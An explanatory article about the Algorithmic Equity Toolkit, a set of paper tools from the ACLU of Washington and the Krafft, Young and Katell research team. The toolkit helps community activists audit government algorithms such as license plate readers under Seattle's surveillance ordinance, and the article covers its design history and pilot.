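# The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit: Krafft, Young, Katell and co-authors on technology audits by community activists (FAccT 2021)

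## The paper, its authors and the Seattle law behind it

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit (AEKit) is a set of four paper tools that people can use to find out which algorithms their local government uses and to question officials about them. It consists of a flowchart, a questionnaire, a system map with definitions, and a fill-in worksheet. The ACLU of Washington (2020), the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, released the toolkit on May 26, 2020. In March 2021, P. M. Krafft, Meg Young, Michael Katell and thirteen co-authors presented it in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates*, a paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). An earlier version appeared in 2019 as *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*.

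Krafft, Young and Katell are equal first authors and together form the Critical Platform Studies Group (CritPlat), which began working with the ACLU of Washington in 2019. Their co-authors include students, designers, data scientists and three ACLU of Washington staff members. The ACLU of Washington, University of Washington institutes and several foundations funded the work. Because the ACLU of Washington was a funder, partner and publisher, and employed some of the authors, the paper is an account by participants rather than an outside evaluation. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit carries "a politics of community participation and activism." At the time, the ACLU of Washington was also promoting legislation to put every automated decision system in government under public oversight, and it wanted residents to be able to take part.

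For the toolkit, the ACLU of Washington defined an automated decision system (ADS) as software or another computer-based procedure meant to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making." The word "aid" makes the definition broad enough to include software that only advises an official. Examples include programs that screen applications for jobs, housing or public benefits, and programs that inform decisions about bail. An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a less obvious example. A camera photographs passing cars, and software converts each plate image to text and checks it against a list of wanted vehicles. The software flags matching cars, but a police officer still decides whether to stop them.

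The "technology audits" in the paper's title are residents' structured questioning of a technology and of the people responsible for it. Residents ask what the system is for, how often it errs and who checks it, and they don't need access to the code. Researchers who audit an algorithm, by contrast, usually run tests on it and measure its errors. The toolkit began as a summer project at the University of Washington's eScience Institute, which described the goal as helping civil rights advocates "identify and audit" such systems. This questioning only works if officials have some obligation to answer, and in Seattle a city law had created one.

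### How the surveillance ordinance works

Seattle adopted its first surveillance ordinance in 2013, after disputes over police drones and waterfront cameras, but it covered only equipment. In 2016 people raised concerns about the police department's acquisition of Geofeedia and Babel Street, two social media monitoring tools that the law did not cover. The ACLU of Washington campaigned for a stronger law, and the city council passed *Ordinance 125376* on July 31, 2017.

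The ordinance defines surveillance as observing or analyzing "the movements, behavior, or actions of identifiable individuals" in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech or association, racial equity or social justice. It expressly treats people as identifiable if combining license plate data with another record could reveal who they are. The ordinance now covers software as well as hardware. With some exceptions, no city department may acquire a surveillance technology until the council has approved both the purchase and a Surveillance Impact Report (SIR).

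1. The city decides which technologies the law covers. For those already in use in 2017, each department reported what it had and the chief technology officer compiled a Master List. Seattle's inspector general and city auditor, Judge and Jones (2020), in *Annual Surveillance Usage Review for 2018*, counted 28 technologies on it, with one more added in 2019. For new technologies the officer files a list of decisions every quarter, with reasons, and the council can overrule them. A resident who thinks the city has left something out can take the matter to a council member.

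2. The department writes the SIR. It must describe the technology, including foreseeable capabilities beyond the proposed use, and set out its purpose, its cost, its likely effects on civil rights and on marginalized communities, and a plan to reduce those effects. It must also contain rules for the data. For a plate reader, that means how long the police keep the records, who may search them and which other agencies receive them. The city posts the proposed report online, so residents can read it before the council does.

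3. The public comments. The department must hold at least one community meeting and respond in writing. The first comment period ran from October 8 to November 5, 2018, with five meetings as well as comment online and by post. According to the city's announcement, which the West Seattle Blog (2018) carried, each meeting would begin with a presentation and then break into small groups where residents could question the department's experts. The department must include every comment and its own responses in the SIR, so an awkward question and a weak answer both reach the council.

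4. The Community Surveillance Working Group assesses the report. The City of Seattle's *Surveillance Working Group Announcement* gives its rules: seven members, four chosen by the mayor and three by the council, with at least five from organizations that represent heavily surveilled communities. The group has six weeks to write a civil liberties assessment, and can ask for two more. Residents can attend its meetings or apply to join.

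5. The council votes. Residents can lobby members beforehand. If the council approves, the department may use the technology only as the SIR describes, and any material change needs another ordinance.

6. Oversight continues after the vote. The inspector general reviews police use each year and the city auditor reviews the other departments. A person whom a material violation has injured can ask a court to enforce the law, after giving the city 90 days' notice to fix the problem. The ordinance provides for court orders and declarations, not for damages.

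Krafft and colleagues describe the working group as part of the 2017 law, but a 2018 amendment, Ordinance 125679, created it. The group is advisory. The council can proceed without an assessment if the group misses its deadline, and it can disregard an assessment it has received. The Urbanist reported that the council later approved a police camera pilot that the group did not support. The group also criticized the police department's plate readers in a letter to the council. Government Technology reported that those readers collected 37,000 plates in 24 hours, a rate of more than 13 million a year. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* now includes the plate readers, and records council approval for every group of reports it lists.

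Timing also favored the departments, which could keep using all the technology they already had while the reports were pending. According to Judge and Jones, no completed SIR reached the council in 2018. Residents therefore probably had a better chance of changing the rules for a technology already in service than of ending its use.

Another limit of the law bears more directly on the toolkit. The law covers a technology only if it is used to watch people, so helping to make decisions about them is not enough, and the words "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" do not appear. Information that people knowingly hand over to receive city services is exempt, and so is the municipal court. The law would therefore not cover a program that ranks applicants for a benefit using their own forms, or one that scores defendants for the municipal court. It comes closest to addressing algorithms in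 the annual police review, which must examine how the department uses surveillance technology to predict behavior.

### What counts as AI

In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), Young, Katell and Krafft took the Seattle ordinance as their main case and surveyed efforts in five other cities. They thought much of the ordinance's procedure would also suit the oversight of algorithms, since it already required agencies to describe a technology, involve the public and set acceptable uses. But they found that "in notable cases" city employees did not identify technologies covered by the ordinance as relying on algorithms or machine learning.

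Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, name two of these technologies, license plate readers and booking-photo comparison software. Plate readers depend on optical character recognition, which converts an image into text, and can misread a character. The photo software uses facial recognition to compare a picture of a person with police booking photos, and can match the wrong face. An employee who thinks of a plate reader as a camera may write a careful SIR about how long the department stores the images and never mention how often the software misreads a plate. The ordinance's list of required contents for an SIR does not include an error rate.

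"Notable cases" gives no count, so the finding shows that the misunderstanding occurs but not how common it is. It also assumes that the employees were wrong, though one could argue that a plate reader is too ordinary to call AI. The 2020 paper tested that objection. In the first of two surveys in 2019, 98 AI researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six technologies and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each was based on AI. The team gave them no definition of AI.

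| Technology | Researchers who agreed at least somewhat that it is AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| License plate reader | 80% |
| Booking-photo comparison software | 74% |
| Roomba robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Forward-looking infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Most specialists classified the two police systems as AI, although a fifth did not agree that plate readers were AI. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, but the team repeated the survey with 108 researchers it reached through social media and professional contacts.

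The team then looked at how policy documents define AI, using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The scheme sorts definitions by whether they compare machines with humans or with an ideal of correct performance, and by whether they concern thinking or behavior. The documents came from AlgorithmWatch's inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Of the 40 English-language documents with AI in the title, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions the team found, 57% emphasized a comparison with human thought or behavior. In the second survey, by contrast, 65% of 86 researchers preferred an example definition built on ideal performance.

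Krafft and colleagues argue that defining AI by comparison with humans draws attention to hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use. Someone using such a definition could easily overlook a license plate reader, which does not resemble a mind. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Companies and advocacy groups wrote many of the documents, and the study does not show that Seattle's employees had read any of them or that a different definition would have changed their answers.

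The remedy in the 2020 paper is a policy-facing definition, meaning one that lets officials and residents tell which systems a rule covers. It has to meet three criteria:

- It includes AI technologies already in use as well as future ones.
- People without technical training can understand it.
- Agencies can apply it in reporting and oversight procedures.

The authors chose as an example the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. As they quote it, an AI system is a machine-based system that, in pursuit of objectives people have set, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." These systems can vary in how autonomous they are. A license plate reader qualifies because it makes recommendations that affect whom the police stop. Under this definition,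 people also remain responsible for the system because they set its objectives.

Whether it meets the third criterion is less clear. Much ordinary office software makes recommendations of some sort, and an agency that has to report all of it may not know where to begin.

### New York City's task force

New York City had already faced this problem. In August 2017, city council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have required agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. A later draft called for a public list of automated decision systems. The council removed every disclosure requirement before passing the bill 47–0 that December. The final version set up a task force with 18 months to recommend how the city should oversee such systems. The law, Local Law 49 of 2018, defined an automated decision system as "computerized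 implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make or help make decisions.

*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a review by a coalition of advocates and researchers, records that the task force then took up the definition as an early priority in the summer of 2018 and spent most of the fall and winter debating it. At a council hearing in April 2019, the chairs admitted that members still had no consensus on the definition and had not reviewed any system specific to the city. In May the chairs announced a checklist for deciding whether a tool was an ADS, and members disagreed about its contents at a public forum the same evening.

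The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) attributed much of the difficulty to the statutory definition in its official report. It found the definition "difficult to work with" because it covered so many tools, including some that only did routine clerical tasks. The task force proposed keeping the wording and ranking systems by priority, based on features such as whether they used machine learning or personal information and how large and lasting their effects on people were.

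One member from outside government rejected that diagnosis. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the member said that non-government members had repeatedly argued for a broad definition, under which a system's context and purpose would determine whether it counted. Even a spreadsheet could then qualify, presumably if it ranked families for inspection but not if it only listed office supplies.

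Other critics thought the definition was a side issue and that the city had withheld the facts. Albert Fox Cahn, who attended some of the meetings, described delays and then outright refusals, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*. A city spokesman answered that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen sessions and had misrepresented the process. But Richardson separately records that one of the chairs testified at the April hearing that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the public or the task force.

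Krafft and colleagues cite New York mainly as an example of trouble with definitions. The lack of a list of city systems probably did as much harm, because task force members had no real systems on which to test a definition. Seattle's employees may have misjudged what a plate reader was, but residents could at least learn from the Master List that the police had one.

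## The four tools and how each one works

A resident who finds a technology on Seattle's Master List still has to work out whether it helps make decisions, who is behind it and what to ask about it. The AEKit divides this work among four tools. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit (AEKit)*, gives their intended order as flowchart, system map, worksheet and questionnaire, though users can vary it.

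### The flowchart

The user starts with one technology and whatever the agency has disclosed about it or an outsider can observe. The flowchart is a decision tree of yes-or-no questions. In substance, the ones that Krafft and colleagues give are:

- Does the technology record input data or respond to it? Input data can be words, photos, sounds, clicks or a location.
- Does it make guesses, predictions or suggestions, or help people make them? Examples are labeling a face by race or gender, and suggesting where police should patrol.
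- Does it annotate, visualize or automatically change data, find patterns or connections in it, or identify people, places, actions or traits?
- Does it use other recorded data, such as databases, maps, laws or social media profiles?

The user ends at one of three verdicts, each qualified with "probably": the technology is probably an automated decision system, it could be a surveillance tool but is probably not a decision system, or it is probably neither. The third verdict adds "but plenty are!" On the ACLU of Washington's website, the first verdict leads to the worksheet and the full questionnaire. The second leads only to Part B of the questionnaire, presumably the half on injustice, and to an ACLU resource called *They Are Watching*.

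The ACLU of Washington (2020) said in its release announcement that the flowchart could also identify a technology as both a decision system and a surveillance tool, but none of the flowchart's three results covers that case. The flowchart would presumably classify facial recognition, which is both, as a decision system. This makes little difference, because that result leads users to all the questions.

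Krafft and colleagues had earlier recommended the OECD's definition of AI, but they deliberately made the flowchart looser. They wanted people to look into borderline and everyday technologies that people don't usually think of as AI, including systems for transportation and housing and "even some uses of Microsoft Excel." A spreadsheet can become a decision system through the way it is used. A housing office might, for example, enter applicants' incomes and past evictions into a spreadsheet and use a formula to turn them into a score that determines whom it calls first, although the city never bought a decision system. In the 2019 preprint, Krafft and co-authors said that conventional software used this way should be subject to oversight too. Specialists don't have a sharp boundary either. The AI Now Institute (2023), a research organization, observes in its own toolkit that machine learning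 has come to include methods that people used to call statistics.

Krafft and colleagues also chose the wording of the questions carefully. Other flowcharts for non-experts, including one from *Technology Review*, use human metaphors, such as whether a system can "see." The team grants that such metaphors may help people notice that someone set the system's objectives. But it had already objected to defining AI by comparison with humans, and it adds that the comparison can lead people to credit software with judgment it doesn't have. People who hesitate to say that a license plate reader sees can easily agree that it responds to photos. The published wording still includes a human metaphor, "guesses," but users who read it can at least tell that the output may be wrong.

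The flowchart can mislead in both directions. In a companion paper, *A Toolkit for Algorithmic Equity and Community Empowerment*, Katell, Young and colleagues accept that calculators and thermostats are algorithmic but of little concern, and they want the flowchart to identify algorithms likely to do harm. Yet its questions are about what a technology does with data, not whom it affects. A weather app responds to a location, makes predictions, finds patterns and uses other records, so it would probably get the same result as software that predicts crime.

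Users can also miss a harmful system, because they can only answer from what they know. Katell and colleagues note that some algorithmic features are hard to detect even when an official or vendor explains the product. If the agency leaves out a feature, the user may wrongly answer no and drop the matter, so "probably not" is a less reliable result than "probably."

### The system map and the worksheet

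Once a user suspects that a technology is a decision system, they can use the single-sheet system map to learn the names of its parts and who is responsible for them. Input data is whatever a technology responds to or records. It becomes recorded data once the technology stores it, and a database is an organized collection of recorded data. Surveillance tools and other sources supply data to databases, which decision systems then use. The diagram connects these parts to the companies that develop the technology, the agencies that use it and the community members it affects, so the user can see whom to question.

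The ACLU of Washington defines "tools" as technologies for gathering, watching or organizing information on people and events "in order to govern their behavior." This definition needs care because it includes a purpose, and residents and the agency often disagree about the purpose. For example, a transportation department might insist that its cameras only count cars. The map shows only how such systems usually fit together, so a user still has to find out details such as whether the city or the vendor holds the database.

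Users apply the map to one real system by filling in the worksheet. The ACLU of Washington tells them to fill in the blanks with their best guesses and information that is easy to find online, and to try a couple of guesses in each larger blank. Users record separately what the vendor, the agency and the community say about the technology. They also separate the intended use from possible misuse. In *Our new toolkit poses critical questions about government technologies*, Krafft (2020) illustrated why this matters with the example that governments could enforce criminal or migration laws using data they had collected to fight the coronavirus.

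The accounts are kept apart because neither the vendor nor the agency is a neutral source. Krafft and colleagues cite research showing that vendors often inflate what their systems can do, and that governments tend to emphasize ideal outcomes over misuse and unintended effects. An agency may also copy the vendor's claims into its own report, and a resident who reads only the report might take them as confirmed. Writing the two accounts side by side lets a resident notice the same phrases in both and ask whether anyone checked the claims.

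Filling in the worksheet reveals gaps and contradictions to raise with officials. But the worksheet mixes guesses with facts, and a guess can become an accusation by the time someone reads it aloud at a public meeting. Marking the guesses would help, because an official who can refute one may use it to dismiss the other entries. Relying on what is easy to find online also favors the vendor and the agency, which have websites and press offices. The community's account may be the least detailed of the three unless the user talks to people.

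### The questionnaire

The questionnaire is a double-sided sheet of questions for government employees, elected officials and vendors. It begins with a list of things policymakers should be able to demonstrate about a system. The questions then cover technical failure, where a system does harm because it doesn't work as intended, for example by matching a photo to the wrong person. They also cover social failure, where a system that works as intended can still cause injustice.

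*SOURCE CODE*, a later policy agenda from the Federation of American Scientists, makes a similar distinction between technical and social failure. Its example of technical failure is Michigan's MiDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment benefits and was wrong in 85% of its fraud determinations. Its example of social failure is software for managing workers, which can intensify surveillance or destabilize schedules even when it is accurate. Tools that courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial are harder to classify. The ACLU of Washington objects that these tools rely heavily on criminal history, so their results reflect racism in policing and prosecution. Such a tool could predict new arrests accurately and still keep some people in jail partly because police had watched their neighborhoods more closely.

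Technical and social failures need different remedies. Better data and more testing can reduce technical failure but may leave social failure unchanged or make it worse. In the preprint, Krafft and co-authors illustrate this with facial recognition. They wanted to ask about accuracy, but also whether the benefits of a perfectly accurate system would outweigh the harm of pervasive surveillance.

The line between the two isn't always sharp. Krafft and colleagues class bias as a technical failure, but a system that misidentifies one racial group more often than another is also unjust. Whether a system works as intended also depends on whose intention counts. If immigration officers search a health database, the software may work perfectly for a purpose the health agency never approved.

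On the technical side, residents ask what evidence of accuracy exists besides the manufacturer's claims, how the system will perform where the agency uses it, and how staff learn to recognize and resolve errors. On the social side, they ask whether the agency will reuse the data for another purpose, how it has checked the data for practices such as racial profiling, and what oversight keeps the system to its stated purpose. They also ask what role the community has in monitoring errors and outcomes.

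Most of these questions begin with "how" or "what" to draw out a real response. An official can simply say yes when asked whether staff receive training, but has to describe something when asked how staff learn to catch errors. The partner organizations also wanted the questions to be tough but answerable, so that they would not "stump" officials. An earlier approach would have brought out tensions that researchers cannot resolve, such as the one between making a system equally accurate for every group and having less surveillance. Few officials could answer questions about these tensions at a public meeting, and a failure to answer would reveal little about the system.

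The team also considered and dropped a yes-or-no checklist that would have led residents to rate a system as low, medium or high risk. They had modeled it on the "negative declaration" in environmental review, a finding that a project will not have significant environmental effects. Krafft and colleagues kept the idea of exploring a technology's risks in advance, but through dialogue. They did not think it was their place to prescribe a policy, such as a ban on facial recognition, and wanted each community to decide whether it was satisfied with the answers.

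Krafft and co-authors made another argument against checklists in the preprint. They warned that wealthier communities had used environmental review to stop development they disliked, with severe effects on affordable housing. They suggested that an independent review of benefits as well as risks might help. The sample questions in the 2021 paper are all about error, misuse or oversight, so a group that relied on them alone could learn very little about whom a benefits program helps.

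The questionnaire is also not neutral about whether to accept a technology. The ACLU of Washington introduces it by saying that these systems are not always necessary, and that some are invasive or risky enough by design to reject outright. Krafft and colleagues openly name "refusal" among their partners' political commitments. They left the remedy open but expected residents to consider rejecting a technology.

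Early drafts had more about privacy, data storage and security. Krafft and co-authors reduced this part because Seattle already had privacy and security policies, which had been in place for four years. A group in a city without such policies would have to put the questions back.

The questionnaire's main weakness is that residents can mistake a fluent answer for a good one. They can ask for an error rate, but the sample questions include no standard for judging whether a rate of 1% is acceptable, and the right standard depends on what happens to a person after an error.

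### Example: a police license plate reader

The following example is an illustration, not a record of an actual audit. Katell and colleagues use license plate readers to show how an algorithm can go unnoticed inside a device that looks like a camera.

**Flowchart.** For a license plate reader, the answer to all four questions is yes. The device responds to photos, suggests to an officer that a passing car may be one the police want, identifies the characters on the plate, and compares them with a recorded list of plates. The flowchart should therefore classify it as probably an automated decision system. But a user who thinks of it as a camera, as some city employees did, might answer yes to just the first question and conclude that it only collects data.

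**System map.** The plate reader's photo is the input data. If the police keep it with its time and place, it becomes recorded data. The collection of these records is a database, and so is the list of wanted plates. The camera is the surveillance tool, and the software that reads the plate and checks the list is the decision system. The people to consider are the manufacturer, the police, whoever maintains the list, and drivers. Turning input data into recorded data matters most to drivers nobody is looking for, because a stored record shows where they were. Axios' *Seattle pauses plate reader surveillance* (2026) reported that a new Washington law caps storage at 21 days, and that Seattle police turned off some readers while they reviewed their policies. A resident filling in the map today would have to check which readers are running.

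**Worksheet.** A vendor will probably emphasize how quickly its product finds stolen cars. Public agencies describe similar purposes. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2021) mentions catching suspects, recovering stolen vehicles and helping people in need. The community's account may be very different. In 2018, officers held Brian Hofer and his younger brother at gunpoint after a reader flagged their car as stolen, according to CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. It was one of more than a dozen cases CBS verified while investigating wrongful stops and abuse of the technology. Under possible misuse, a resident could write that several local police departments had authorized the U.S. Border Patrol to use their plate reader databases, and that in other cases the agency had access without the departments'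 express permission. University of Washington researchers found this, according to The Herald, a newspaper in Everett, Washington.

**Questionnaire.** The resident can now ask about particular errors, such as confusing plates from different states. Katell and colleagues explain that some readers do not detect which state issued a plate, so police could mistake a driver from Arizona for one from Pennsylvania with a similar plate number. Suppose the police want a Pennsylvania car with the plate ABC1234, and an Arizona car with the same number drives past. The software reads "ABC1234" and finds that number on the list, and an officer receives an alert for the wrong car.

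In this example the software read every character correctly, so a vendor could report a very low rate of misread characters without revealing the problem. Misreading is also more likely because states design plates differently. According to AAMVA's *Best Practices Guide for Improving Automated License Plate Reader Effectiveness* (2012), the guide originated when border officials asked whether stacked letters count as part of a plate number. No national standard existed, and many of the rules for creating plate numbers varied from state to state.

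The number of errors also depends on how many plates the readers scan. On a day when Seattle's license plate readers collect 37,000 plates, a hypothetical misread rate of 1% would produce 370 misreads. Most of these would trigger no alert because they wouldn't match anything on the list, so residents should ask what share of alerts are wrong as well as what share of plates are misread.

The table shows how a resident might tell a weak answer from a useful one. The answers are invented.

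| Subject of the question | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | The manufacturer reports high accuracy | An outside test that counts wrong states as well as wrong characters |
| Local performance | The system works well in other cities | Results from Seattle streets, including at night, in rain and with out-of-state plates |
| Staff training | All officers complete a course | The steps an officer takes to compare the plate, state and car with the alert before a stop |
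| Reuse of data | The department shares data only for law enforcement | The name of each agency with access and the purposes for which it may search |
| Oversight | Officers follow department policy | Who reviews the search records, how often, and what happens after a violation |

The first three rows deal mainly with technical failure. Even if the police could answer all of them well, the license plate reader could still fail socially. Katell and colleagues point to the correlation between unpaid parking tickets and racialized poverty. If police use an accurate reader to look for cars with unpaid tickets, it will lead them disproportionately to poor drivers from racial minorities. The Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* raises another possible use, alerting police whenever an out-of-state car enters their area. A reader that recognized states perfectly would solve the Arizona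 problem but also make this monitoring easier.

### Example: a text-generating assistant

Krafft and colleagues say the flowchart's flexibility makes it more adaptable to new technologies, "including those beyond today's known or used AI." They released it in 2020, before text-generating assistants were in wide use, so these assistants are a reasonable test of that claim. As a second illustration, suppose a city benefits office gives its staff an assistant that summarizes applications and drafts replies. As the ACLU of Northern California explains, developers build such systems from large amounts of information, much of it scraped from the internet. The systems learn patterns in that information and generate text in response to prompts.

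The answer to the first and third questions is clearly yes, because the assistant responds to words and automatically changes its input when it summarizes an application. The second is less obvious because a draft letter doesn't look like a prediction, and a user would need some technical knowledge to recognize that the system produces text by predicting it. But a draft that recommends approving or refusing an application is clearly a suggestion. The answer to the fourth question depends on what counts as "other recorded data." It is yes if the assistant can search the city's files. If the assistant relies only on what it learned in training, the user has to decide whether the training text counts, and the examples of databases and maps don't help much.

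Most users would probably conclude that the assistant is a decision system, so the flowchart does work on a technology its designers had not examined. This is not a very demanding test, though, because the questions are broad enough to cover a weather app and so will fit most new software. The flowchart is less helpful in distinguishing an assistant that drafts notices about office hours from one that recommends cutting off someone's benefits, because both respond to words and generate text.

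The questionnaire needs more adaptation. Residents can still ask about independent tests and staff training, but accuracy is harder to define than it is for a plate number, because a summary can contain only true statements and still leave out the medical condition that made the applicant eligible. The assistant may also give different answers to the same request, and the vendor may replace the underlying model after the city has tested it. Residents would need to add questions about how often the city repeats its tests and whether staff read the original application before they act on the summary.

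## How activists shaped and tested the tools

The AEKit's plain wording and short sheets came largely from activists' comments on drafts. The first conversations took place in May 2018, according to the timeline in Krafft and co-authors' 2019 preprint. The ACLU of Washington wanted technical experts to support its advocacy and wanted help explaining why policymakers should involve communities. That summer the researchers studied the surveillance technologies Seattle had disclosed and concluded that the public needed a better understanding of algorithms. Design work began in 2019. The table combines the preprint's timeline with the later account by Krafft and colleagues.

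| Date | Who prompted the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | The researchers | They proposed a tool to help policymakers identify algorithms, with a checklist of red flags |
| January–February 2019 | eScience Institute | The team added a technical component |
| February 2019 | Community partners | Partners would take part throughout, as well as in panels near the end |
| June 2019 | ACLU of Washington | Organizers and activists became the main users |
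| June 2019 | Members of partner organizations | The team designed the tools for use in public comment periods |
| July 2019 | Participants in design sessions | The drafts became less technical |
| August 2019 | Three panels of activists | The tools became shorter and dealt more with harm |
| Late 2019–early 2020 | The team and a graphic designer | They redrafted the flowchart and added the worksheet and system map |

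### From officials to organizers

The original plan, in the eScience Institute's *Developing an Algorithmic Equity Toolkit with Government, Advocates, and Community Partners*, listed state and local government employees as the first group of users and advocates as the second. This made sense because the researchers had found that city employees were overlooking algorithms in their own systems. In June 2019, the researchers met with the ACLU of Washington to ask how it did its advocacy and what would help. Afterward, they decided to write the toolkit for organizers and activists instead.

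Michael Katell told Keller-O'Donnell (2019), in *Team develops 'Algorithmic Equity Toolkit' at Data Science for Social Good program*, that residents needed enough knowledge to press officials to explain and justify their technologies. The toolkit therefore addresses the employees' mistakes only indirectly, since an employee will learn of an overlooked algorithm only if a resident notices it and asks.

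The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, is a guide for city employees, who invite affected residents to a 90-minute introduction to AI and then to a discussion of the system the city is considering. The residents receive gift cards, and the agency writes the report. These sessions give people more preparation than a paper handout can, but they happen only if the agency decides to hold them, whereas organizers with the AEKit can start asking questions without an invitation.

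Two other organizations joined the ACLU of Washington as partners. Densho, which preserves the history of the incarceration of Japanese Americans during World War II, wanted ways to teach people without technical training about algorithmic bias. The Washington chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR-Washington), a Muslim civil rights group, was concerned that agencies had used surveillance technology to track Muslims unfairly. Advocates also told the team that police could use license plate readers at houses of worship or political protests.

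According to the eScience Institute's *Methods*, the student team's account of the project, the meetings with Densho and CAIR-Washington turned the toolkit toward surveillance. This is probably why the flowchart has a separate result for surveillance tools that make no decisions. The students had ten weeks and could not meet every group in the ACLU's coalition. They acknowledge that some community voices had more influence than others. A tenants' union, for example, might have asked for more about housing and benefits.

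The change of users also helps explain why the checklist became a questionnaire. Krafft and colleagues later gave a political reason, but the students also had a practical one. Their partners wanted to help activists who knew very little about government technology. The students could not expect those activists to answer complex technical questions or rate a system themselves, but the activists could ask an official to explain it.

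### The dispute over technical terms

The team asked data scientists to judge whether the definitions in its drafts were accurate, and civil rights advocates to judge whether the tools were useful and clear. Krafft and co-authors report that the two groups gave starkly different feedback. The data scientists preferred detailed descriptions that correctly identified machine-learning concepts such as classification and clustering, but such language easily overwhelmed the community participants.

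Classification sorts items into categories people chose beforehand, for example by labeling each benefits claim as suspicious or ordinary. Clustering groups similar items without preset categories. It might divide the same claims into five groups and leave staff to work out what the claims in each group have in common.

The difference between classification and clustering can help residents and organizers choose what to ask, but not if they give up on the first page. Investigators can check whether the claims that a classifier labeled suspicious were fraudulent, so it makes sense to ask for an error rate. Clusters usually have no correct answer to check against, so it is more useful to ask how staff treat the people in each group.

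The released flowchart uses neither term, although its question about finding patterns and identifying things roughly covers both. Users can answer it correctly without knowing the difference, but they don't learn that the two methods can go wrong in different ways.

In July 2019, participants in the design sessions asked for less technical material so that more people could use it. The team responded by explaining less about machine learning and adding questions about how people use a system. One new question, which a resident can ask without understanding the software, was "Is the operator being trained in the accuracy levels of the system?"

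The students found that the flowchart's yes-or-no questions could not show how a decision system works, so they replaced it with an identification guide containing examples. The team later returned to a flowchart and created the worksheet for the open-ended thinking that a flowchart doesn't allow.

### The August 2019 panels

The three panels consisted of race and social justice activists, immigrant rights activists, and activists for formerly incarcerated people. The team paid the panelists and used Diverse Voices, a method the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab developed for getting feedback on a draft from underrepresented groups. Meg Young had co-written its guide. Facilitators asked how technology affected the panelists' communities, which parts of the toolkit were most and least useful, and what should change.

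The panelists found several barriers to using the drafts. The team responded by shortening the toolkit for use in the field and focusing it more on harm. Corinne Bintz, one of the students, had already told Keller-O'Donnell that a meeting takes up a large share of a nonprofit worker's time, so the tool had to be "quick and easy to use."

The published accounts do not give the size of the panels or separate what each one said, so it is hard to tell whether, for example, the immigrant rights activists wanted something the other panels did not. The preprint says only that the project's many participants had "diverse and sometimes conflicting priorities" and that the team could not meet every expectation.

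### The facial recognition demonstration

The 2019 version also included an interactive web demonstration of facial recognition. The eScience Institute, not the activists, proposed a technical component because it thought one would suit the students' learning goals. The students first tried to build a demonstration of predictive policing with an open-source program called Civic Scape, but they had trouble loading data into it.

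The students then used OpenFace, a free facial recognition program, with 60 celebrity photos divided equally among women of color, men of color, white women and white men. They compared ten other celebrity photos with these 60 and selected the eight closest matches for each. The program gives each pair of photos a score, and a person must choose the threshold at which a score counts as a match. A loose threshold produces more false matches, and a strict one misses more true matches. The students wanted to illustrate this choice, along with racial bias and the effect of poor images.

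The scores ranged from 0.15, for photos of two different people, to 1.384, for two photos of the basketball player LeBron James. In the preprint, Krafft and co-authors call them similarity scores and report that they were generally higher for celebrities with darker skin. If the software scores different people with dark skin as more alike, a single threshold will produce more false matches among them. The researchers considered the result consistent with earlier research on skin tone and accuracy. But the demonstration could only illustrate a known problem, not establish it, because the reported range mixes pairs showing the same person with pairs showing different people, and ten photos are far too few to measure bias.

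The team was more worried that people who saw software make mistakes on darker faces might conclude that developers should train it on more of them. But for CAIR-Washington, which feared the tracking of Muslims, a more accurate system could be more harmful. In their presentation slides, *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit*, Bintz, Guetler and colleagues (2019) wrote that "fixing inaccuracies does not solve the problem."

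The students added case studies and statements from activists to the demonstration to make this point. According to the preprint, a more complete version would have covered the harms of accurate facial recognition more fully. The released toolkit has no demonstration, and Krafft and colleagues do not explain why. The worry about accuracy may have been one reason, though a website is also less convenient than a sheet of paper at a public meeting.

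### Three lessons, and the final version

*Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity* (Katell and colleagues, 2020) presents the same worry as one of three lessons from the project. It warns that describing harm as "algorithmic bias" suggests that more accurate data is the solution, so people may not ask whether anyone should use the technology at all. The released questionnaire only partly applies this lesson, since it still covers accuracy and error before injustice.

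They also concluded that many meaningful ways to make algorithmic systems fairer are not technical. For example, an agency can improve operator training without changing any code. Their other lesson was that community organizations get the most value from materials made for their local setting, which in Seattle meant preparing people for a particular comment period under a particular law. These lessons are reasonable, but they come from one project, and the team did not compare its local materials with more general ones.

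Over the following months the team analyzed the feedback, and new funding from the ACLU of Washington paid for a graphic designer. The team tested the documents with screen readers for blind and low-vision users. It had also wanted to publish the toolkit in several languages but could not find the money. The lack of translations was a serious gap for a project that had consulted immigrant rights activists. ACLU of Washington's *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit Digital Download* (2020) is dated April 11, about six weeks before the public announcement. A version with further accessibility edits followed on June 16.

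### The June 2020 pilot

A month after the release, the team tested the toolkit with community members and advocates who were unfamiliar with it. The ACLU of Washington ran the pilot during a regular meeting of the civil rights coalition, on Zoom because of the pandemic. The team wanted to learn how accessible and usable the toolkit was, and which parts participants found most and least valuable.

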